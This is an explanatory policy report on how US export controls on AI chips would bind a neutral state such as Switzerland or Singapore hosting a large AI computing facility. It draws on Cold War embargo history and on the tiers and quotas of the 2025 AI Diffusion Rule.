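# Export controls and neutral states as hosts for large AI computing facilities

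## How export controls reach a data centre in a third country

Export controls are laws that govern which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, where they may go and what the buyer may do with them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the chips used to train and run advanced AI models, with the main target being China, which is building its own export controls. Nearly all of these chips depend on American technology at some stage of production, so the US government also claims authority over chips that foreign companies make, sell and install entirely outside the United States.

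Both sets of controls affect a recurring idea in AI diplomacy, that of placing some shared work in a neutral country, one outside the US and Chinese camps. Switzerland and Singapore are the usual candidates. The work might be joint research, model testing, or verification that each rival is keeping to an agreement, and the hope is that both would trust such a site more than one on the other's soil. A neutral host can offer land, electricity and courts, but it cannot make the chips. Whose consent does it need to install a large AI facility and keep it running?

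### Neutral in law, non-aligned by policy

Switzerland and Singapore both stay outside the two camps, but only Switzerland has neutral status in international law. The European powers recognised that status in 1815, and it brings duties as well as rights whenever other states are at war. Singapore joined the Non-Aligned Movement in 1970 and avoids a formal alliance with either power as a matter of policy, which a later government could change without breaking a treaty.

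A neutral's duties in a land war come largely from the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), signed at The Hague. Under Article 7, a neutral need not prevent the export to a belligerent of arms or anything else an army can use. Under Article 8, it need not stop a belligerent from using telegraph and telephone cables or wireless apparatus, whether the state or a private company owns them. A neutral may still restrict either, but under Article 9 it must apply any restriction impartially to both belligerents and hold private cable owners to the same standard.

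On this reading, if the United States and China were at war, Switzerland could let its companies sell computing time to both or forbid sales to both. A Swiss ban on Chinese customers alone, copied from American rules, would be hard to reconcile with Article 9. It is unclear how closely a rented chip resembles a telegraph cable, because the drafters of 1907 had nothing like it in mind. Article 3 could also matter, because it bars belligerents from setting up apparatus on neutral soil to communicate with their forces. Article 5 obliges the neutral state to stop them, so a facility that served one side's military could put the host in breach.

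These rules do not bind anyone at present, because the convention applies only in war, and under Article 20 only when every belligerent is a party to it. In peacetime, Switzerland can follow or ignore American chip controls without violating the convention. The convention protects a neutral host's territory, but no article requires a great power to sell to the host or limits the conditions the seller attaches, so the host remains dependent on its suppliers.

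### Where American technology enters the supply chain

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the AI chips in Meta's and Microsoft's clusters, while Google and Amazon design chips for their own clusters. Chip designers mainly use software from two other Californian firms, Synopsys and Cadence. A Swiss or Singaporean start-up designing its own chip would very probably use the same tools.

Fabrication happens mostly in Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC prints the designs onto silicon. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, using light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. The plant also uses etching, deposition and inspection tools from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The finished processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea or Micron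 in the United States, and a packaging plant to join the parts. All of these inputs can run short, so a host with every legal permission may still have to wait for chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, notes that two generations of Nvidia chips compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, has also attached rules to these early stages. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) introduced controls on some high-bandwidth memory and clarified those on the software keys that unlock certain tools. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued a few weeks later, covers foundries and packaging companies. According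 to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless its designer has approved or authorised status or they can otherwise overcome the presumption. In November 2026 BIS reduced the number of ways to overcome it for chips whose designers are in countries that need a licence for AI chips, which now include Singapore. A neutral state that designed its own processor would therefore still face US controls when it had the chip made.

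Contract manufacturers then mount the chips in servers, often in Taiwan, Mexico or South-East Asia. The servers are also controlled, because the US list has separate entries for computers and other equipment containing controlled chips. After delivery, the data centre still depends on Nvidia for firmware, drivers and updates, and US rules forbid anyone to use, store or service an item knowing that it reached its owner in violation of the controls. That prohibition explains an assurance BIS gave in its 2026 guidance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that BIS told bona fide data-centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips, though BIS evidently thinks it could require this.

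### From shipment to licence

BIS publishes its controls as the Export Administration Regulations, and the first step is to check whether they cover a shipment. They can apply to exports, which leave the United States, and to re-exports, which move a controlled item from one foreign country to another, as when a distributor in Singapore sends servers to Geneva. They can also apply to in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within one foreign country, so a Zurich company that sells its server racks to a neighbouring company may need permission from the US government.

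BIS decided in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in a third country. BIS narrowed this gap in November 2026 by introducing a licence requirement for data centres that serve such customers.

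Most AI chips are made in Taiwan and, as foreign goods, would ordinarily fall outside American law, but the foreign direct product rule brings them under it. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out two ways this can happen. A foreign-made item is covered if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, such as controlled American design tools. It is also covered if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself a direct product of such technology or software. A major component can be any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, and a leading chip factory contains a lot of American machinery that fits this description.

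The rule has several versions, each with a product scope and a country scope, and an item has to meet both. The version for certain spacecraft items covers only arms-embargoed countries and two other groups under embargo or similar restrictions. The version for advanced computing chips also once covered only a limited list of countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 scheme that sorted all countries into three tiers and that BIS never enforced, extended it to the whole world. In November 2026, BIS formally abolished most of the rest of that scheme but kept the worldwide scope, a decision Morrison Foerster calls a major development. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Geneva is therefore under US jurisdiction all the way, even when the shipment needs no licence.

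Classification comes next, and for chips it rests mainly on one number, the total processing performance or TPP. BIS takes the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplies it by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each value that the chip handles:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that has become the common unit for measuring AI computing, performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. In 8-bit mode it performs twice as many operations, 1,979 trillion per second, but 1,979 × 8 gives the same score. BIS multiplies by the number of bits so that a manufacturer cannot change the score by quoting the speed at another precision. If a chip's score does differ between precisions, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the doubled speeds that makers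 advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. In 2023 BIS set the main threshold at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score.

One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the usual conversion, which divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. The unit is crude because it ignores memory. Nvidia's later H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, according to IFP, which makes it better for many tasks although its TPP is no higher.

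Whether a controlled chip needs a licence depends on where it is going, what it is for and who is behind the buyer. The destination licence requirement depends only on the country. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. A:5 and A:6 hold allies and other states that get lighter treatment, including Switzerland in A:5 and Singapore in A:6, while the D groups hold countries of concern. D:1 covers national security, D:4 missile technology and D:5 arms embargoes. China is in all three, and several Gulf states are in D:4. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of November 2026, extended the destination licence requirement to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a raised risk of diversion there, meaning that buyers send chips on to someone other than the declared recipient. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent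 in the United States are exempt from the requirement in these five countries if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in Singapore without the destination licence that a Singaporean institute would need.

An end-use control depends on what an item will be used for, and it applies in every country. The new data-centre control is of this type, so it covers Switzerland, for which no destination licence exists, as fully as Singapore. It also includes a headquarters test, which classifies a company by the country where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, wherever its servers are. A Swiss foundation buying chips for Swiss researchers would pass both the end-use and headquarters tests. If it later offered a large share of the same machines to a Chinese company, it would need a licence for that change of use, even though no chip had moved.

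An applicant's chance of getting a licence depends largely on the policy under which BIS reviews the application. A presumption of approval means that BIS will normally grant the licence, and a presumption of denial means that it will normally refuse. Case-by-case review falls between the two. BIS can change the presumption without removing the licence requirement. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some sales to China, of chips up to roughly the H200's class, from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, cover much more than the sale itself. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States, the sales must not reduce foundry capacity for American customers, and the recipient must screen its own users to prevent unauthorised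 remote access. A neutral host that applied for a licence could expect similar conditions, though usually with a more favourable presumption.

### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

Two rounds of rules created most of this structure. On 7 October 2022 BIS created new control categories for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, restricted supercomputer and chipmaking uses in China, and limited what American citizens and companies could do to help. The first threshold combined processing speed with the speed of the links between chips, and Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that had slower links. A year later BIS (2023) replaced that test with a simpler one based on performance. It also extended the chip licence requirement and the foreign direct product rule from China and Macau to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5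 or A:6. Applications for destinations outside D:5 and Macau received a presumption of approval unless the recipient or its ultimate parent had headquarters in D:5 or Macau. From then on the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a licence for chips that a locally owned competitor could buy without one. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) stresses that this part of the law predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so it remained in force while BIS declined to enforce that rule.

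### Why foreign companies comply

A Swiss or Singaporean court need not accept the American view of jurisdiction, and US officials cannot enter a Geneva data centre without permission, so the controls rely on suppliers to comply. ChinaTechNews' *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) points out that a company can be prosecuted under the foreign direct product rule even if it has no American factory, staff or exports, and that a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of $1 million. For a server maker or cloud operator, losing access to Nvidia's next generation of chips may be the worse threat. BIS can cut off that access by adding the company to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties to whom others may not ship controlled goods without a licence.

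Suppliers' caution extends the effect of export controls beyond what the law requires. In comments on the 2022 rules, one respondent warned BIS that small firms and even large foreign multinationals would "over-comply", refusing lawful business because few people could understand the regulations. BIS did not accept that the rules were so unclear, but it simplified the chip calculations in response. Whether or not the rules were that unclear, a supplier that is unsure about a project with Chinese participants can decline the order, leaving the neutral host with no BIS refusal to contest.

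Governments also face pressure. In the November 2026 rule, BIS announced that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that these countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower standing in the US control system. A state's own companies could therefore be harmed if it refused to help enforce American controls.

### How large a frontier facility is

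How much this matters to a host depends on the scale of its plans. Frontier compute means computing power on the scale used to train the strongest current models, and the best public yardstick comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* gives these figures for the largest sites by computing power in late 2026, all of them in the United States:

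| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 |

The computing equipment in Colossus 2 has an estimated capacity of 1,246 megawatts, close to a fifth of Switzerland's average electricity demand. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives about an 80% chance that a site's power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also notes that a site may divide its machines among many jobs, so the largest site does not necessarily host the largest training run.

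A host that wanted to stay at the frontier would also need new chips every year or two, and each delivery would fall under the US rules in force at the time. According to Epoch AI's *Largest Data Center Compute*, the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 was the largest that September, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but a site of that size would now have less than 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Large sites do exist outside the United States. Epoch AI put DayOne Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor, at about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, seven months before Malaysia became one of the five countries that need a destination licence.

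A centre for testing or verification could be far smaller, because running a finished model takes much less computing than training one, but it could still fall under export controls. The data-centre control of November 2026 applies when a site provides companies from D:5 countries or Macau with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, or roughly one two-thousandth of Colossus 2.

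## Neutral states under the Cold War technology embargo, 1949 to 1994

Neutral states depended on American technology long before AI chips existed. From 1949 the United States and its allies ran an embargo against the Soviet bloc. Switzerland, Sweden and Austria had no part in writing its rules, but all three followed a large part of them, often in secret.

### CoCom and the countries outside it

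The allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what not to sell. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019), a history of five European neutrals that draws on CoCom's archive, traces the committee to meetings in Paris in November 1949 and January 1950. Its founders were the United States and the European members of NATO except Iceland. CoCom was secret at first and had no official name. The original ban ran "from needles to anchors", according to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, and in later decades it narrowed to high technology, including computers.

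Sweden and Switzerland were free to join CoCom but refused, arguing that membership would be incompatible with their neutrality. This was a political judgement, since international law did not require them to stay out. CoCom's members worried about both countries because Swedish and Swiss industry could make many of the embargoed goods. In the early 1950s Czechoslovakia also tried to buy such goods through them. The European members were unwilling to ban exports of a product that a neutral competitor would go on selling, so gaps in Swedish or Swiss controls could weaken those of France and Britain.

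The United States could close these gaps by delaying or refusing export licences for the American raw materials and machinery that the neutrals needed. Jensen-Eriksen treats fear of such retaliation as the simplest reason the neutrals cooperated, but not the only one. Many officials and business owners in these countries were anti-communist and did not want to help the Soviet Union.

### The Hotz-Linder agreement

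According to a 1951 paper in U.S. State Department files, trade with the Soviet bloc made up about 6% of Switzerland's total trade and was falling, though strategic goods were a significant share of Swiss exports to the bloc. The Swiss government valued this trade mainly as proof that it treated both sides alike.

The Swiss had made concessions before the main negotiations began. They controlled re-exports of Western goods and promised to hold their own strategic exports to the *courant normal*, or normal flow, meaning the level of 1949–50. This would keep Swiss companies from profiting by taking over orders that CoCom countries had turned down. The idea came from the Second World War, when Switzerland tried to keep up only normal business with every belligerent (Stankovsky 1990, *Österreich und das COCOM*). Britain and France accepted the offer, but the United States did not. It blocked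 many Swiss purchases of essential American goods until Bern invited a delegation to talk.

The two sides met in early July 1951. Patterson (1951) reported the Swiss opening offer and the American calculations in a secret telegram, *The Minister in Switzerland (Patterson) to the Secretary of State*. Swiss exports of the goods in question had averaged about $3 million a year in 1947–48 and $5 million in 1949–50. The Swiss proposed to license $5 million of new orders a year, spread over 24 of the 102 listed items, and to sell none of the other 78. They also wanted to honour existing contracts, which came to about $6 million for 1951, so exports that year could reach $11 million, roughly double the "normal" level. The quotas included about $1 million of goods that Switzerland did not produce, such as nickel and diamonds.

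The American negotiator, Harold Linder, wanted an embargo on everything on CoCom's main list, with some allowance for old contracts. Patterson (1951), in a second telegram under the same title, recorded that the Swiss called an embargo "impossible" because of their special position and said that neutrality required normal trade. Linder replied that the United States also had a special position, since it was taking casualties in a war. When a Swiss negotiator asked what would happen to the pending licences for American exports to Switzerland, Linder said he could not possibly recommend them under existing circumstances. His delegation was convinced that this firmness had shaken the Swiss.

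On 23 July the Americans and the Swiss reached an oral "gentlemen's agreement", named after Linder and the Swiss trade official Jean Hotz. Switzerland would cut its exports of many strategic goods from the normal level to an "essential" level (*courant essentiel*). This was looser than the rules for CoCom members, so the Americans did not get the embargo they had asked for. But Switzerland had accepted American limits on goods that Swiss factories made.

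Bern could present the result as its own policy because there was no treaty to publish. Dodis, the database of Swiss diplomatic documents, lists a Federal Council decree on the surveillance of exports under 11 June, six weeks before the agreement, so part of the legal framework was already in Swiss law. The government later added that neutrality covered only political and military matters. Its better argument was that a neutral should not profit from an embargo. Stankovsky similarly argues that Austria would contradict its neutrality either by openly helping to enforce an embargo or by becoming a means of breaking it. That reasoning supports a normal level of trade, but not a cut below normal that applied to only one side.

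The agreement did little damage to Swiss trade except in machinery, and in 1952 exporters did not use up their quotas. They were also losing interest in the East because of Soviet bureaucracy and the poor choice of goods to buy in return. According to Jensen-Eriksen, the Federal Council ended the agreement in September 1954, after CoCom had relaxed its lists, but went on restricting the trade. The CIA's *Switzerland* (1987), a secret study of Swiss export law, describes the 1951 understanding as still in operation, with annual value limits that the two governments revised for inflation. The limits set under the agreement probably stayed in force after it ended.

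By then Switzerland had a full control system, and its list of controlled goods came directly from CoCom's. Its main instrument was an import certificate called the "Swiss Blue". If the exporting country asked for one before licensing a sale, the Swiss government certified that the goods were for use in Switzerland and that nobody could re-export them to the Soviet bloc without a Swiss licence and the original exporter's consent. The United States always asked for the certificate, but France, Britain and Italy often did not, and then the buyer needed only a Swiss licence to re-export the goods, which officials granted routinely.

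The CIA study also describes the limits of Swiss cooperation. The Swiss government would not let American officials inspect buyers on Swiss soil, although Swiss officials would make the same checks at American request. It also refused to consult Washington about particularly sensitive exports, arguing that this would amount to joining CoCom. A finished product counted as Swiss if controlled foreign parts made up no more than 10 to 15% of its value, however sensitive those parts were. Swiss-registered companies could trade in Western technology that never entered Switzerland, because Swiss law did not cover business conducted abroad.

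### Sweden, from ball bearings to computers

Sweden gave similar assurances in June 1951, after the United States had limited and delayed sales of strategic materials. It promised not to re-export American strategic goods and to avoid selling its own to the East where possible. The government told companies to refuse orders for goods on CoCom's lists unless it had approved them, and to hide the reason by claiming they lacked capacity or raw materials. Polish buyers who could not get ball bearings in Sweden bought them from NATO countries instead, and concluded that Sweden was stricter than NATO's own members.

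The Datasaab affair tested these assurances in the sale of a computer system. In 1975 Stansaab, a company owned equally by the Swedish state and the manufacturer Saab-Scania, signed a contract worth about 320 million kronor for Soviet air traffic control, including a system for Moscow. The system needed an American licence, which had not arrived by the spring of 1977. Equipment was piling up in Stansaab's storerooms, and the Soviet Union wanted the system working for the 1980 Olympics. The business weekly *Veckans Affärer* reconstructed what happened next from board minutes and interviews. JPRS's *West Europe Report* (1981) published the article in English for US officials.

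According to this account, Stansaab's managers considered three possibilities: no licence, a licence for part of the system, or buying the parts that worried the Americans elsewhere. In July 1977 the chief executive, Gunnar Wedell, filed a new application that left out the most sensitive radar functions. The board learned of this in September, when Saab-Scania's representative asked about it and had his dissent recorded in the minutes. The omitted parts included extractors, which pick out aircraft from radar signals, and the licence did not cover them. The magazine argued that the Moscow centre needed extractors to guide aircraft that lacked the right onboard equipment. It also accused the government of breaking a promise to keep the United States informed of deliveries. Stansaab, which by then had merged with Datasaab, did deliver a system, but *Datasaabaffären och amerikansk exportkontrollpolitik*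 (2024), a paper from Lund University, describes the breach of American rules as only supposed.

In November 1983 the Swedish authorities stopped a shipment in the port of Helsingborg. The Press' *Computer probe* (1983) reported that police and customs officers were watching four crates thought to hold one of the world's most militarily sensitive computers, on its way to the Soviet Union. The American company Digital Equipment had apparently delivered it to South Africa. West German officials seized another part of the consignment of Digital's VAX machines. According to Tech Monitor, the US Defense Department later swapped the captured computers for an old IBM machine, which it used to track export licences.

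A Swedish company had designed the Moscow system around American parts, so the dispute was over what its licence covered. The VAX machines were finished American products that had only passed through Sweden, and this kind of diversion has been a problem for Singapore since 2024.

### Austria and the import certificate

Austria had less freedom than the other two in the early years, because Soviet troops occupied part of the country until 1955. *Austria* (Rathkolb 2006) describes a joint control programme that American officials set up with Austrian ministers in the autumn of 1948. By 1951, a screening committee in Vienna had examined more than 4,500 applications for American goods and marked 380 for refusal. Austria adopted permanent neutrality in October 1955, but its policy on the embargo hardly changed. Four months later the foreign minister, Leopold Figl, told the cabinet that "the instinct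 for economic self-preservation" obliged Austria to comply, since it might otherwise face an embargo itself.

Cooperation also benefited Austria. In 1957 Vienna beat Geneva to become the seat of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Rathkolb credits this partly to Austria's early acceptance of American leadership in nuclear technology, and notes that American experts protected the Vienna plan when support for Geneva was growing. The agency's first director general was an American, although many members wanted someone from a neutral country. Under a 1959 agreement, the United States gave Austria $350,000 towards a research reactor and lent it 50 kilograms of uranium, which remained American property.

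Controls eased during the détente of the 1970s and tightened again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In the autumn of 1982 two Pentagon officials, Fred Iklé and Richard Perle, publicly named Austria as a route for strategic technology. The US Commerce Department then restricted licences for exports to Austria. Stankovsky explains that Austria feared losing its place on the list of countries eligible for bulk licences, which let an American manufacturer supply approved foreign customers without applying each time. Individual licences took a very long time to obtain, and Austrian industry relied heavily on American high technology.

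A chip factory may have been the deciding reason Austria amended its foreign trade law. The state-owned steelmaker VOEST was losing money and had promised not to dismiss workers, so it was looking for new products. It took 49% of a joint venture with American Microsystems to make customised chips at Unterpremstätten in southern Austria. The United States attached strict conditions to the technology licences. Austrian politicians had long denied that there was a problem, but officials drafted the amendment in the second half of 1984, and it took effect on 9 January 1985.

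Until then the Austrian import certificate had rested on a private promise to the trade ministry, which could only inform the foreign authority if an importer broke it. The amendment gave the certificate legal force, with penalties of fines and up to two years in prison. An importer could not re-export the goods without permission, even after processing them, and anyone who bought them in Austria had to accept the same conditions and keep records. Exports of computers also needed a permit. Austria still avoided controlling finished products in general, because that would have meant formally adopting CoCom's list. Officials used the list indirectly, however, because they needed some rule for deciding when a product with controlled parts could leave the country. Stankovsky suspects the system may have been stricter for Austrian companies than CoCom's was for its members.

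The United States wanted more, especially control over goods in transit. In April 1987 Ronald Reagan told the Austrian ambassador, Thomas Klestil, that goods in transit made Austria a target for illegal diversion. According to American notes for the meeting, Austrian authorities had already "bent the rules" to stop some of these shipments without the legal power to do so. In July the two sides set out the new controls in an unsigned 12-page memorandum. A further amendment in 1988 made a CoCom-based list official and gave the authorities access to goods in transit. By then Switzerland and Sweden had preferential treatment from the United States, so Austria was catching up with other neutral states as much as with NATO.

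### The price of supply

Neutrals outside CoCom had no say over its embargo lists, yet they had to keep proving they could be trusted. Denmark, a member, could resist American proposals alongside other small countries and kept a fairly independent trade policy, while Sweden negotiated alone and conceded more. Jensen-Eriksen notes that the neutrals never formed a bloc, although one would have strengthened their position. They still had a commercial advantage, because their controls were looser than CoCom's and communist governments seemed to regard them as less dangerous partners. During the Korean War they supplied about half of all non-communist exports to socialist Europe, and their share was still close to 40% at the end of the 1950s.

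The neutral states could also bargain with their own goods, such as Swedish ball bearings and Swiss machinery, and could buy from more than one Western supplier. Britain made computers, and by the 1970s the United States was allowing it to sell slower British models to the East to keep Britain engaged with CoCom. CoCom disbanded in March 1994. In *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994), the National Academies judged high-performance computing particularly hard to control because leading-edge technology became mainstream within a few years.

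Production of advanced AI chips is far more concentrated than the supply of embargoed technology was during the Cold War. An embargo works faster the more completely one country dominates supply, as Stankovsky observed, although even a monopolist has to stop buyers from rerouting goods through third countries. In the 1980s, Switzerland could buy controlled equipment from a French or Italian company that had not asked for a Swiss Blue. A neutral host buying Nvidia's chips today faces the same American rules whichever country the seller is in.

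## The January 2025 rule: three tiers of countries and chip quotas

The Hotz-Linder agreement of 1951 restricted Swiss sales to the Soviet bloc. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in office in January 2025, limited the AI chips that neutral and non-aligned countries could buy. Published by BIS as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions and quotas that depended on the country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025. The text still shows in unusual detail what the United States might ask of a neutral host that wanted frontier compute.

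### Three groups of countries

BIS divided the world into three groups, which analysts soon called tiers. The top tier contained the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were European: Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had acted to prevent diversion and whose companies it expected to use advanced AI for the common security interests of the United States and its allies. A neutral state can tighten its customs controls more easily than it can show that it shares an alliance's security interests.

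But neutrality alone did not keep a country off the list. It included Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance, but not Poland or the Baltic states, which are in NATO. CSIS, a Washington think tank, infers in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the United States also wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement matched its own.

Companies based in the top tier could buy chips for use there without a licence, but the rule attached conditions, although the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described these sales as unrestricted. The buyer had to certify that it would not, without BIS's permission, pass the chips to anyone based outside the top tier or rent them to such a customer to train a frontier model. BIS defined a frontier model as one trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, excluding openly published models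 and any less capable than the best of them. A Swiss institute could therefore not avoid the limits by renting machines in Germany. Nor could a Swiss company use the exception for its own German data centre, because eligibility depended on where a company had its headquarters.

The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, including China. BIS kept its existing restrictions on them and applied a presumption of denial to license applications for any quantity of chips. Countries in neither the top nor the bottom tier fell into the middle one, which included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted about 120 countries facing caps in this tier. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes them as having conditional access, subject to caps and strict due diligence.

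### How a middle-tier country could get chips

The main routes are listed below, with BIS's limits converted at 15,832 TPP per H100.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Any buyer not based in a D:5 country or Macau | 26.9 million a year per owner | 1,699 |
| Country quota | Buyers with a licence for each order | 790 million per country for 2025–27 | 49,900 |
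| Enlarged quota | The same buyers, if their government had signed an arrangement with Washington | Up to 1,580 million per country for 2025–27 | 99,800 |
| National validated end user | Approved companies based outside D:5 countries and Macau | 633 million per company and country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000 to 319,900 |
| Universal validated end user | Approved companies based in the top tier | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one middle-tier country | Depends on the company |

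Orders under the small-order exception needed no licence and did not count against the country's quota. The White House expected the exception to cover the overwhelming majority of orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. Sellers had to ship directly to the owner, without a distributor, and notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. BIS combined the purchases of all companies with the same ultimate parent, so a company could not multiply its allowance by opening subsidiaries.

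Larger orders needed a licence, which normally lasted one year. Applicants could request one only with a firm purchase order. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for the country reached the quota, and after that it would refuse. The quota was the same size for India as for Luxembourg, and it covered all three years together. A country that used it up in 2025 could get no more chips this way until 2028, unless some of its existing ones failed or left the country.

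A government could up to double its quota by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with US national security interests. According to the White House, signing governments would align their export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. BIS created a list for countries that had given such assurances, but it was empty when the rule came out.

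Companies that wanted to build on a larger scale could become validated end users, buyers that BIS has vetted in advance and that can receive chips without a licence for each order. BIS had opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the new rule split it into a universal and a national version.

The universal version was for companies based in the United States or one of the 18 partners. A single authorisation would let them build in any top-tier or middle-tier country if they gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the top tier, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. So a middle-tier country could get a large site fairly easily by inviting an American cloud company, but the company would own the chips.

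The national version was also open to companies based in the middle tier, which needed a separate authorisation for each country where they operated. The cap rose every quarter through 2025 and 2026. BIS's figures are all exact multiples of 15,825 TPP, slightly less than the score of an H100, so it seems to have started from round numbers of chips, with 100,000 by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS intended these caps to stay about 12 months behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models. Each company had its own cap, separate from the country quota, so a country with several approved companies could have hosted far more chips than one company's cap allowed.

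Both versions came with security conditions. Operators had to meet the US government's standards for cloud services that handle highly sensitive data, and a US-accredited assessor had to certify this every year. Server areas could not have windows. Operators also needed procedures to prevent anyone, presumably including the host government, from seizing the chips. A company applying for the national version had to name its current and potential customers and explain how it would prove that the chips were still in the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

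BIS could also review an operator's records on site. Switzerland might have found this hard to accept, because it had refused American inspections during the Cold War.

Two further exceptions mattered less to countries hosting frontier compute. One let private companies receive chips without a licence if they were developing, manufacturing or storing the chips, but it did not cover training AI models. BIS also exempted weaker chips, as well as powerful chips that their makers had not designed or marketed for data centres.

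### A 100,000-chip facility in a middle-tier state

Suppose an international research body headquartered in a middle-tier state wanted to own and run a facility with 100,000 H100s, or 1,583.2 million TPP. Under the small-order exception, it would need 59 years to acquire the chips. The normal country quota would cover only half of them. Even the enlarged quota would fall about 200 chips short, with nothing left for other licensed buyers in the country.

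The body could not become a universal validated end user because its headquarters were outside the top tier. It could rent the facility from an American or allied company that had this status, but the 7% limit meant the company would need at least 1.43 million H100-equivalents worldwide, nearly as many as in Colossus 2.

The facility would only just fit under the cap for national validated end user status. The cap at the end of 2025 was 1,582.5 million TPP, about 45 chips too low for the facility, but it rose to about 120,000 H100s in January 2026. The body would apply to BIS as owner of the chips and certify that it would follow the guidelines. If another organisation operated the machines, it would need its own authorisation. Any other party that handled part of the work, such as physical security, might have to give written assurances. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy would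 join Commerce in reviewing the application.

The text is inconsistent on whether the host government also had to sign. Under the section on applications, assurances between the two governments "may be sought" before BIS grants the status. The guidelines for validated end users, however, make companies eligible only if their government has an arrangement with the United States, and BIS may revoke the status if either government ends the arrangement. A cautious host government would have assumed that it had to sign, and that the facility's supply of chips would then depend on its relations with Washington.

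The published descriptions of these arrangements do not spell out what the host government would promise about China. Aligning its export controls with American ones would probably mean adopting at least some of the restrictions on China. The guidelines are much more specific about what the operator must promise:

- It must show that it does not depend on Chinese companies for advanced AI chips or advanced networking equipment.
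- It must be free of Chinese ownership, control or influence that raises security concerns, and must report Chinese investments and loans above a small threshold.
- It may have no ties to military or military-intelligence end users, including joint research, and must report all cooperative activities with Chinese companies.
- It must follow the US limits on investing in Chinese technology, even though it is not American.
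- It may not give unescorted access to the data centre to anyone who has worked for China's government, military or intelligence services, and must vet former employees of Chinese companies more closely.

These terms would rule out most forms of equal partnership between the United States and China. A Chinese government seat on the governing board could count as foreign influence, and a Chinese state scientist could enter the machine hall only with an escort. BIS still allowed some Chinese use, since the guidelines let operators offer remote access to finished models and rent out chips for running them. American officials would also need access for their reviews. Many international organisations have legal protection against entry to their premises, and this one would have to waive some of it.

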